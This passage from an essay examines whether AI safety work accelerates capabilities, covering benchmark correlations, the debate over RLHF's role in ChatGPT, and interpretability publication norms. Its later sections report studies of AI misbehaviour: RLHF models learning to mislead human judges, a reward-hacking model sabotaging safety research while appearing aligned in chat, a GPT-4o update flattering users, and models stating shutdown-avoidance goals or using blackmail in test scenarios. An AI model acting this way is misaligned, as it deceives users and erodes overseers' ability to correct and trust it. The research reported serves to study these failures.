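| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it studied correlated strongly with models' capabilities. It found a similar pattern when it compared safety scores with the computing power used in training, which could be estimated for 21 of the chat models.

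A negative figure means that more capable models score as less safe. This follows almost directly from the design of WMDP, an exam on dangerous subjects in which a model gets a higher safety score by doing worse. WMDP scores therefore track capabilities about as closely as QuALITY scores do, but in the opposite direction. A company can raise its WMDP score by building a less capable model, so a high score alone doesn't show that anyone has made the model safer.

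### Why intuition is a poor guide

Ren and colleagues stressed how hard it is to tell in advance which benchmarks will be independent of capabilities. For each area of safety, they set out plausible arguments on both sides. For instance, one could argue that robustness will come with intelligence because a superintelligent system would never fall for simple tricks, or that it won't because optical illusions fool even intelligent people. The measured correlations with capabilities varied by benchmark. The correlation was 81.5% for an older robustness test made of deliberately difficult sentences, but negative for all three tests of jailbreaks. For BBQ, a test of social bias, it was −37.3% on questions with too little information to answer and 76.8% on questions with enough.

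Calibration shows why the choice of metric matters so much. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended calibration as a way to make models more truthful without advancing capabilities. One common way to measure it is the Brier score, where lower is better. If c is the model's confidence and a is the share of its answers that are right at that confidence, the score is

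average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model has the better (lower) score only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a metric that uses only the first term.

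This is good evidence that two benchmarks with similar descriptions can behave very differently. It is weaker evidence that researchers can't predict the difference, because Ren and colleagues didn't ask anyone to guess the correlations before measuring them. Hendrycks wrote the arguments for both sides himself. Ren and colleagues also noticed that, in much of the data, tests of what a model knows about ethics correlated with capabilities, while tests of how it tends to behave did not. They warned readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring. A researcher could test her intuition by writing down her guesses for a dozen new benchmarks and then running the analysis.

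### What the correlations leave open

To find out whether a safety method raises capabilities, a researcher has to compare the same model before and after applying it, because a correlation across models doesn't show the effect of a particular method. Suppose she trains a model to reject common misconceptions, and its TruthfulQA score rises by 20 points while its MMLU score stays the same. She has improved truthfulness without a measurable capabilities externality, even though TruthfulQA scores have an 81.2% correlation with capabilities across models.

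Ren and colleagues knew this, but doubted that people would keep to such comparisons once a benchmark became popular. They pointed out that Google DeepMind had reported, as a safety measure, results on the half of BBQ that tracks capabilities, although BBQ's creators included that half only as a contrast to the other. The correlations are therefore a good reason to distrust a company's claim that its new, larger model is safer because it scores higher, but not to dismiss a controlled experiment on one model.

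A property that improves with capabilities may still need work. Ren and colleagues suggested that researchers should usually work on other problems, since larger models will probably improve on this one anyway. But their correlation uses only the order of the models. If five models, from least to most capable, behave safely in 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% of cases, the correlation is 100% and the best model is still dangerous. A researcher who raised that figure to 99% before anyone deployed the model would have made an improvement that greater capability was not about to produce. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have a correlation near zero.

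The low correlations are also imprecise. If the 26 chat models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the CrowS-Pairs correlation of 28.5% would run from about −12% to 61%, compared with about 64% to 92% for a correlation of 82%. Many of the models come from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports early results of this kind that disappeared as the researchers tested more models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. The ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models tested, but only 0.16 among 20. The headline score, which gives more weight to catching unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the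 21 models on that score. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability therefore depends on which score researchers use.

Correlations can also come from differences that have little to do with the question. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, scores on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at 0.84 with cultural sensitivity and −0.47 with attack success rate. After adjustment for each model's average and each language's average, these correlations shrank to 0.23 and −0.03. So a model that was unusually knowledgeable in one language was not noticeably harder to attack in that language. This suggests that teaching a model more need not make it safer, even where knowledge and safety go together overall. It doesn't refute Ren and colleagues, because the adjustment removes the differences between models that they wanted to study.

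### Newer measurements

The largest follow-up so far partly confirms the original study. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, as it was for WMDP. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias. The overall findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't seem to be specific to older models.

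Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure. Whether two benchmarks shared this grading method predicted their agreement better than whether they shared a subject. The capabilities score doesn't show this problem, so a safety benchmark may look independent of capabilities partly because, unlike the capability tests, it isn't a multiple-choice exam.

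Tests of behaviour have mostly continued to show weak or negative links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular user ranking of models. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), models that did better on most capability benchmarks got worse safety ratings from people, but each correlation was based on only four average scores. Wang and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to use blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety among 21 models. The correlation shrank to −0.16 among 40 models, though the change could be due to chance. They also found that models from different companies differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were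 similar. Developers' choices may explain this, but the comparison can't establish the cause.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Even after carefully comparing a model before and after a change, a researcher can't tell from a gain of five benchmark points how much she has sped up AI. In 2023, Tom Davidson and three co-authors proposed measuring improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better prompts or fine-tuning, in a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. This gain is how many times more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the new technique. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to increasing that computing power more than fivefold.

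The TruthfulQA results in *Representation Engineering* are detailed enough for a rough example. When its authors asked Llama 2 models to rate how truthful each answer was, the model with 7 billion parameters got 32.2% of the questions right, the one with 13 billion got 50.3%, and the one with 70 billion got 59.2%. When they read the truthfulness direction inside the smallest model instead, it got 57.4% on average. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of size between the two larger models, a model would need about 50 billion parameters to get 57.4% by rating answers. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, and Meta trained all three models on about the same amount of text. The gain is therefore

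50 billion / 7 billion ≈ 7

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, a sevenfold gain is worth about ten months of progress. But *Representation Engineering* did not bring advanced AI ten months closer. The figure applies to one set of multiple-choice questions, and a model that is better at picking out misconceptions isn't necessarily better at writing code or doing research. The comparison also slightly favours the new method, because *Representation Engineering* used a few extra examples to choose which part of the model to read. The result depends on the baseline too. Under the standard way of scoring TruthfulQA, the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest, so the gain can't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

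To use compute-equivalent gain in the break-even calculation, a researcher would have to measure it on a wide range of tasks that matter for AI development, then estimate how soon someone else would have found the same improvement. Human preferences are a broader test than TruthfulQA, and RLHF, a safety technique, has done far better on that test. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

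## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

People who accuse safety researchers of speeding up AI usually cite RLHF as their main example. Researchers worried about AI risk did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI then used it to turn GPT-3 into something the public wanted. The argument over whether those researchers should have done the early work is unusually concrete, because that work is finished and people on both sides have given numerical estimates of its effects.

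### How RLHF works

A language model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text a user types. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since web pages contain both. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then applied three steps:

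1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people pick the better one of each pair.
2. The developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick.
3. They use reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

They can then collect comparisons of the new answers and start again. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

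P = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first answer leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Because the reward model can score any answer, developers can train the language model on far more answers than people could read. They also penalise the language model for drifting too far from where it started. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened that penalty, the scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, because the language model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

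### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a system's actions and train it to take the ones they judged well. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive for this. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that they weren't. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour. The paper estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

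Christiano wanted to do the same with language models by mid-2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first such project in 2019, and the summarisation work followed in 2020. Some of the team then started applying the method to OpenAI's products.

The result was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Besides comparing the 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3, the paper compares models of the same size. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so a better prompt closed part of the gap without further training.

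ChatGPT came out in November 2022. John Schulman, who led its development, said in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his team built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training early in 2022. They found chat data easier to collect than instruction data, because people have an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk, while "complete this text helpfully" confuses both the model and the people rating it. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and said they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster.

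### Christiano's defence

That same month, Christiano defended his early work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued mainly that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. Someone who fears that AI will learn to deceive the people rating it can't study this, or persuade many others to care, until a model has learned from ratings. Several proposals for supervising AI that is more capable than people need the same techniques. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.

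Christiano admitted in the comments that this follow-up work mostly failed on GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of GPT-3's smaller versions, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. He said the objection he found most compelling was that researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to small models.

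He also accepted that his defence fails if training on human evaluations can never align dangerous AI, since most of the benefits would then not be real. But he didn't think anyone had shown that it can't. Nearly all the arguments that the approach must break down apply at some unknown point above human level. He thought the arguments that a model will pretend to be aligned made such pretence plausible, but didn't justify being 90% sure of it rather than 50%. A reader who is already 90% sure will therefore find little in the essay to change her mind.

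His second argument was that somebody else would have developed RLHF once it was worth money. Safety researchers started earlier, so they had several extra years to build on the method while companies had little use for it. The argument is consistent because it counts both the benefit and the harm of having RLHF early. The admission about scale weakens it, though. If debate works only with models about as large as the ones companies can sell, most of those extra years were of little use to safety researchers either.

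The third argument is about overhang. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would keep underestimating language models while the underlying models improved. When someone finally made the models' abilities obvious, investment and progress would both increase suddenly. He thought it much better for the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to speed up suddenly. He also expected most useful safety work to happen close to the dangerous period, when researchers can study systems that actually deceive people, so losing a month in 2023 would matter less than losing one at the end.

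Christiano put rough numbers on this in an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If developers lost a year of progress now, he guessed, they would later make up half to two-thirds of it by making the easy improvements faster, leaving a net delay of four to six months. That still makes delay good, and by then Christiano thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably been net negative through acceleration alone. He also said that the overhang depends on chip production. He would consider a pause harmful if Nvidia kept making chips throughout it, but he doubted that Nvidia could do so without demand from AI companies. This weakens the overhang argument as a defence of RLHF, because companies would also have bought fewer chips if chatbots had been less impressive.

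In the same interview, Christiano argued that alignment work could never be net negative if the only harm from faster AI were less time for alignment. His argument is right for the field as a whole, but a single project can still fail Steiner's break-even test.

In a footnote he added to the essay long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had made progress a few tenths of a percent faster in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

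### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. ChatGPT had just succeeded, and he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

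Habryka had been saying for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. His opponents had replied that if it were so valuable, companies would already be working on it. They had also said that the safety benefits depended on their own work, because nobody else was likely to do it. Habryka thought ChatGPT showed that they had been wrong about the obstacle, and that they could no longer say somebody else would have removed it, because they had earlier argued the opposite.

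Christiano thought RLHF explained only a small part of ChatGPT's impact. He attributed more of it to GPT-3.5 being much better than GPT-3, ChatGPT being easy for anyone to try, and few people having noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. Schulman's account gives this some support, because GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and had impressed everyone at OpenAI who saw it. Christiano also complained that if people credited every important event in AI with effects as large as Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, those effects would add up to many times the actual total.

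Habryka then set out his arithmetic. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that it varied by about half from year to year, and that new products caused about half of that variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. Christiano had been thinking of a much smaller total, and said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised this broader measure of investment by 2% to 5%. He also took back part of his complaint, because the variances of independent events add up, rather than their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events can each move it by $10 billion.

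The two then converted their dollar estimates into time. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go to general AI research far more directly than most AI investment does, making each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies.

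| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share in ChatGPT's success | Small | At least half |
| How much sooner because of early RLHF work | A few days (his own part) | At least 4–8 weeks |
| Delay that remains after developers catch up | A third to a half | No figure given |

At the midpoints of their ranges, Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT is about five times Christiano's. If Christiano's "a few days" for RLHF means four, Habryka's estimate of 42 days is about ten times as large. Christiano would also discount each day by a factor of two or three because developers catch up later. So they disagree mostly about causation, and less about how much a week matters. The comparison is rough because Christiano's few days cover only his own contribution, and including other people's work on RLHF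 would narrow the gap.

Even Habryka's figure of 42 days doesn't by itself make RLHF net negative. If losing a year adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier worked example, losing 42 days adds about 0.12 points. Anyone who thinks RLHF is a real step towards aligning powerful AI could easily believe that it lowers the risk by more than that. But Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, which a figure in days doesn't capture. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the existing AI labs and would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more than themselves.

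Christiano thought there was a stronger case against safety researchers for helping to train large language models than for their work on RLHF.

### Whether supervised training would have been enough

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Microsoft's Tay, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on page 19. He was torn at the time over whether people should do such work, but published a firmer conclusion in 2025. But Tay is the wrong comparison for judging RLHF, because OpenAI had other ways to make a polite chatbot. The main alternative was supervised fine-tuning on good conversations, and Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained that way would have had a very similar effect.

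InstructGPT's headline result doesn't test this, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model had both supervised training and RLHF, while GPT-3 had neither. The researchers also trained a supervised version without RLHF, which people preferred to GPT-3 with a good prompt but liked less than the full InstructGPT of the same size. That comparison holds the underlying model fixed but not the amount of human effort, because the full version also learned from human rankings of answers to tens of thousands of prompts.

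The summarisation experiment favoured RLHF more strongly. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF beat a supervised model ten times its size. But the supervised model had learned from summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts, and many of these summaries were poor. RLHF can produce answers better than the examples a model starts with, though a company could also pay for better examples.

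The main evidence in the comments on Christiano's essay came from two OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and the model outputs that reviewers rated highest, and had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on its first day, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data or used other methods between the two models, in which case RLHF accounts for even less of the improvement. On the other hand, text-davinci-002 was also trained with human feedback, since people had rated its training examples, and some commenters considered this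 a kind of reinforcement learning.

In February 2023, Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as a test of what companies would have sold without RLHF. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it by supervised methods, and Habryka called the result economically unviable. But Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in that it could search the web, which let users plant text for it to find, and it ran on an early version of GPT-4. One commenter noticed that it repeated itself more than older supervised models did, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly. Microsoft at first responded by limiting each conversation to five turns, one of the cruder fixes that Christiano expected companies to use if they had no RLHF.

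The case does show why average ratings may mislead. A company worried about its reputation cares most about the worst thing its chatbot will say to someone trying to provoke it. One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent terrible ones. If so, both men could be right about the evidence they considered.

Later experiments tested supervised training more directly. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. The experiment shows that a capable base model needs little supervised data to become an assistant people like. It doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the underlying models were different. The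 model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, far too few for a product with millions of users. But hardly any of the 1,000 training examples concerned harmful requests, so adding more of that kind might have helped.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that an untuned model could match some models trained with RLHF when its prompt included three worked examples and some instructions. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) gave a reason for caution about all such ratings. They trained models on ChatGPT's answers, and raters judged most of the new models' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style but had barely improved on factual accuracy or on tasks that the training data didn't cover.

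The cleanest comparison is in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which compared a 7-billion-parameter model that had only supervised training with a copy that had the same training plus RLHF. RLHF raised the share of answers that people preferred to text-davinci-003's by about ten percentage points. That is a useful gain, but it is hard to believe that it made the difference between a hugely popular product and an obscure one.

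Schulman gave a similar answer on the Dwarkesh Podcast when asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5. He thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. With several rounds, in which people edited the model's own answers and trained it on the results, someone "could have gotten pretty close". He also thought that a model OpenAI had trained with RLHF and released shortly before ChatGPT would have been decently close if it had a chat interface, though worse at recognising what it didn't know.

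Overall, this evidence favours Christiano on whether OpenAI could have made a popular chatbot without reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence on whether OpenAI could have made one that a cautious company would keep available to the public. The method Schulman described also still needs people to correct a model's outputs repeatedly, which is a large part of what the early RLHF researchers had shown to be practical.

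### The charge that RLHF hides problems

Another objection would apply even if RLHF had not sped up AI. The method trains a model to produce answers that look good, so it may remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing the problem. Developers would then feel safer than they should and, as Dai argued about legible problems in general, might deploy sooner.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the raw behaviour. They can also train a model on the judgements of people with little time or knowledge, then have better-informed people check how often it fooled those judges. He doubted that visible problems would push companies to find deep solutions if they didn't have RLHF. He thought a company would try many other quick fixes first, and would probably end up using RLHF anyway.

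Researchers have since run almost exactly the experiment he described. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, and gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but more convincing, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the questions and 18% on the programs.

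In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made the model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Using more varied prompts in the safety training was one of the measures that helped.

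So the charge is right about what RLHF can do, and Christiano was right that it would let researchers produce and study realistic examples. His reply is less reassuring about companies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its pre-release tests had looked good. Users noticed the problem quickly because flattery is easy to see, but competent deception would not be.

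Some commenters on Christiano's essay feared that RLHF would give models agent-like personalities with goals such as avoiding shutdown. They cited a 2022 Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF stated such goals, but another commenter pointed out that large enough models in the same study did so without RLHF. Another piece of evidence, that RLHF had made models' answers strangely uniform, turned out to come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with supervised methods rather than RLHF. Christiano thought that RLHF was probably not much more or less dangerous than imitation, and that only experiments could settle the question.

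### What has happened since 2023

Some of the claims from 2023 can now be checked. Private investment in generative AI did rise sharply, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. Private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so some of this money would otherwise have gone to other kinds of AI. The increase is large enough to include Habryka's $10 billion, but the figures don't separate ChatGPT's effect from GPT-4's, let alone isolate RLHF's share.

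Christiano's claim that others would have built RLHF has held up reasonably well. Habryka had said that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. But DeepMind had described one in September 2022, for a chatbot called Sparrow. However, the paper's senior author, Geoffrey Irving, had led the early language work at OpenAI, and Habryka had asked for examples from people unconnected with Christiano's group. Meta's Llama 2, trained on more than a million human comparisons, followed in July 2023, but by then ChatGPT had shown that the method was commercially valuable. Google researchers had independently published work on supervised instruction training in 2021. It is therefore fairly certain that companies would have had usable assistants without Christiano, but less certain when they would have had RLHF.

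Parts of the method have since changed. In 2022, Anthropic began letting a model, guided by written principles, make many of the comparisons that people used to make. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed how to train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and Meta used this technique for Llama 3. Developers still use some form of preference training to shape a chatbot's manners and refusals, but it is now one of several training stages.

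The newer stage is more troubling for Christiano's defence, because he had written that RLHF did not appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk. Since late 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and this has made models much better at reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training raised one model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The reward comes from a checker and involves no human ratings, so the method isn't RLHF, but RLHF was the main reason engineers had spent years learning to run reinforcement learning on language models. Neither Christiano's estimate of a few days nor Habryka's of weeks included this indirect contribution. Its size is uncertain, since the gains from checkable rewards are large enough that companies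 would have learned the techniques for that purpose alone.

The overhang argument is much harder to test. Governments did pay more attention to AI in 2023. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and it and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. Spending did not slow down later to make up for the early rush. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $150 billion on capital projects in 2023 and more than $350 billion in 2025. But Christiano claimed that the rise would have been even steeper if ChatGPT had come later, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

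The follow-up safety work came slowly. In 2021, OpenAI researchers used a version of Leike and colleagues' plan to help people judge summaries of whole books, by first summarising short passages. In 2024, they trained a model to criticise computer code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, though it also reported some that weren't there. The same year, Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that the human judges could not read (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

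These are real results, and all of them used models that RLHF had shaped or methods that grew out of it. But they came up to seven years after the 2017 paper, mostly once models had become large enough to sell, and none has replaced ratings by people and AI as the usual way to align a commercial model. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to align superintelligence, less than a year after announcing it. Christiano's argument that an early start on RLHF would allow years of work on harder problems has therefore held up less well than his argument that it did not speed up AI very much.

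## The dispute over interpretability research

Good answers from a model trained with RLHF don't show whether it is honest or has only learned to seem honest. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying its internal workings. If they succeed, a company could look for signs of deception inside a model before releasing it. But people who understand how a machine works can usually improve it, so some researchers worry that anyone who understands a network well enough to align it will also know how to make it more capable.

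Most of the dispute is about mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, much as a programmer works out what a compiled program does without its source code.

### Deciding what to publish

The alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, described three ways in which this work could speed up capabilities:

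- Someone who tries to make a network easier to understand may find a way to make it more capable. They knew of no case where this had happened.
- A finding about how networks work may give someone else an idea for a better one. They knew of two such papers, and had confirmed the connection with the authors.
- Interpretability tools may speed up ordinary development, for example by showing an engineer whether a model has learned a concept yet.

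They also mentioned lesser risks, including that companies may train models to pass the tests for deception that researchers publish. Those models may still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover.

On the other side, publication lets more people build on a result and find its mistakes, brings new people into the field, and helps unknown researchers get jobs and grants. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommended deciding case by case how widely to share a finding. A private document reaches a few trusted colleagues, a post on an alignment forum reaches a public that mostly cares about safety, and a preprint or conference paper reaches many people who mainly want to improve AI. They recommended sharing findings that could greatly help capabilities with trusted colleagues first, and said the rest can go to everyone.

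They thought the riskiest findings would be basic insights into how networks work, such as a full explanation of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. They saw little risk in finding another circuit of a familiar kind, or in probes, which are simple detectors that read one property from a model's internal activity.

They also warned that a few findings will probably account for most of the effect. Suppose that 99 papers each bring advanced AI closer by a minute and the hundredth brings it closer by ten days. A researcher who has seen the first 99 do almost no harm has learned almost nothing about the hundredth.

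### Openness and closure

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told Hobbhahn and Chan for their essay that he thought the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish. His reason was that a researcher whose result would do harm if published should probably have worked on something else. He wanted interpretability to become a large field with many academics, which requires open papers, and he accepted that some of those academics would want to advance capabilities.

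Nanda thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models without helping anyone understand them. But he considered the indirect effects too hard to trace, and feared that worrying about them would paralyse people. He especially wanted beginners to stop worrying, since a first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous advance.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also supported interpretability research in 2023, but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and agreed that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would produce serious capabilities advances first, so it would need to become private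 before that happened. He favoured a network of researchers at different organisations who share results freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important for people to stop publishing direct capabilities research.

Nanda and Soares largely agreed about the papers of 2023 but disagreed about whether researchers should prepare to stop publishing. Soares's plan depends on recognising when to stop and having a trusted network ready by then. In the online discussion that followed, even a supporter of closed research could suggest little for independent researchers beyond legal agreements and a website where authors choose who reads their work.

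Secrecy also does more harm if interpretability is a set of tools rather than a few deep insights. One commenter compared interpretability to cars and software libraries, which became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and fixed them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. Another replied that understanding the components doesn't mean understanding the AI that someone builds from them.

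### Whether weak tools show anything

When Hobbhahn and Chan wrote, interpretability had contributed almost nothing to capabilities, and many people found this reassuring. Lucius, a researcher they identified only by first name, thought it merely showed how bad the tools were. He guessed that aligning a language model might require understanding it well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who could do that could probably design something much better than current models. On this view, weak tools do no harm but don't help with alignment either.

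The argument is easy to state as a formula. Suppose that a tool of quality q lowers the risk of catastrophe by bq and, by speeding up AI, raises it by cq. The net benefit is

(b − c) × q

Better tools make this number larger or smaller but never change its sign. If b is less than c, interpretability is slightly harmful now and will become very harmful once it works. Nobody has noticed any harm, but that shows only that q is small.

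The formula assumes that both effects grow at the same rate, which may be wrong. Stephen Casper, another researcher, pointed out that many methods of making a network easier to understand make it perform worse. Engineers will not use those methods in their products, so improving them could increase the benefit without increasing the harm. Nanda thought the two effects probably do rise together, but that interpretability is far better on balance than most capabilities work. However, work can be much better than ordinary capabilities research and still be net negative.

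### The first concrete case

The two papers that Hobbhahn and Chan knew of both drew on Anthropic's discovery of induction heads, which are circuits that continue repeated patterns. Suppose that a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. One part of the network has stored with each word a record of the word before it, so "Potter" has a record of "Harry". The induction head matches the second "Harry" to this record and predicts "Potter". Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these circuits may account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

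Induction heads rely on attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer (the standard design for language models) use every earlier word when processing each word. Attention compares about n² pairs of words in a text of n words, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation for this step. State space models avoid these comparisons by processing the text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size. They need much less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at language.

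Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used Anthropic's work to find out why. They gave small models two artificial tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to learning from the prompt. In one, the model sees a special symbol, and when the symbol appears again it must recall what came after it. In the other, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then one letter, and must produce the matching number. Existing state space models did poorly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to pass both tests. Its output is

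Q × D(S(K) × V)

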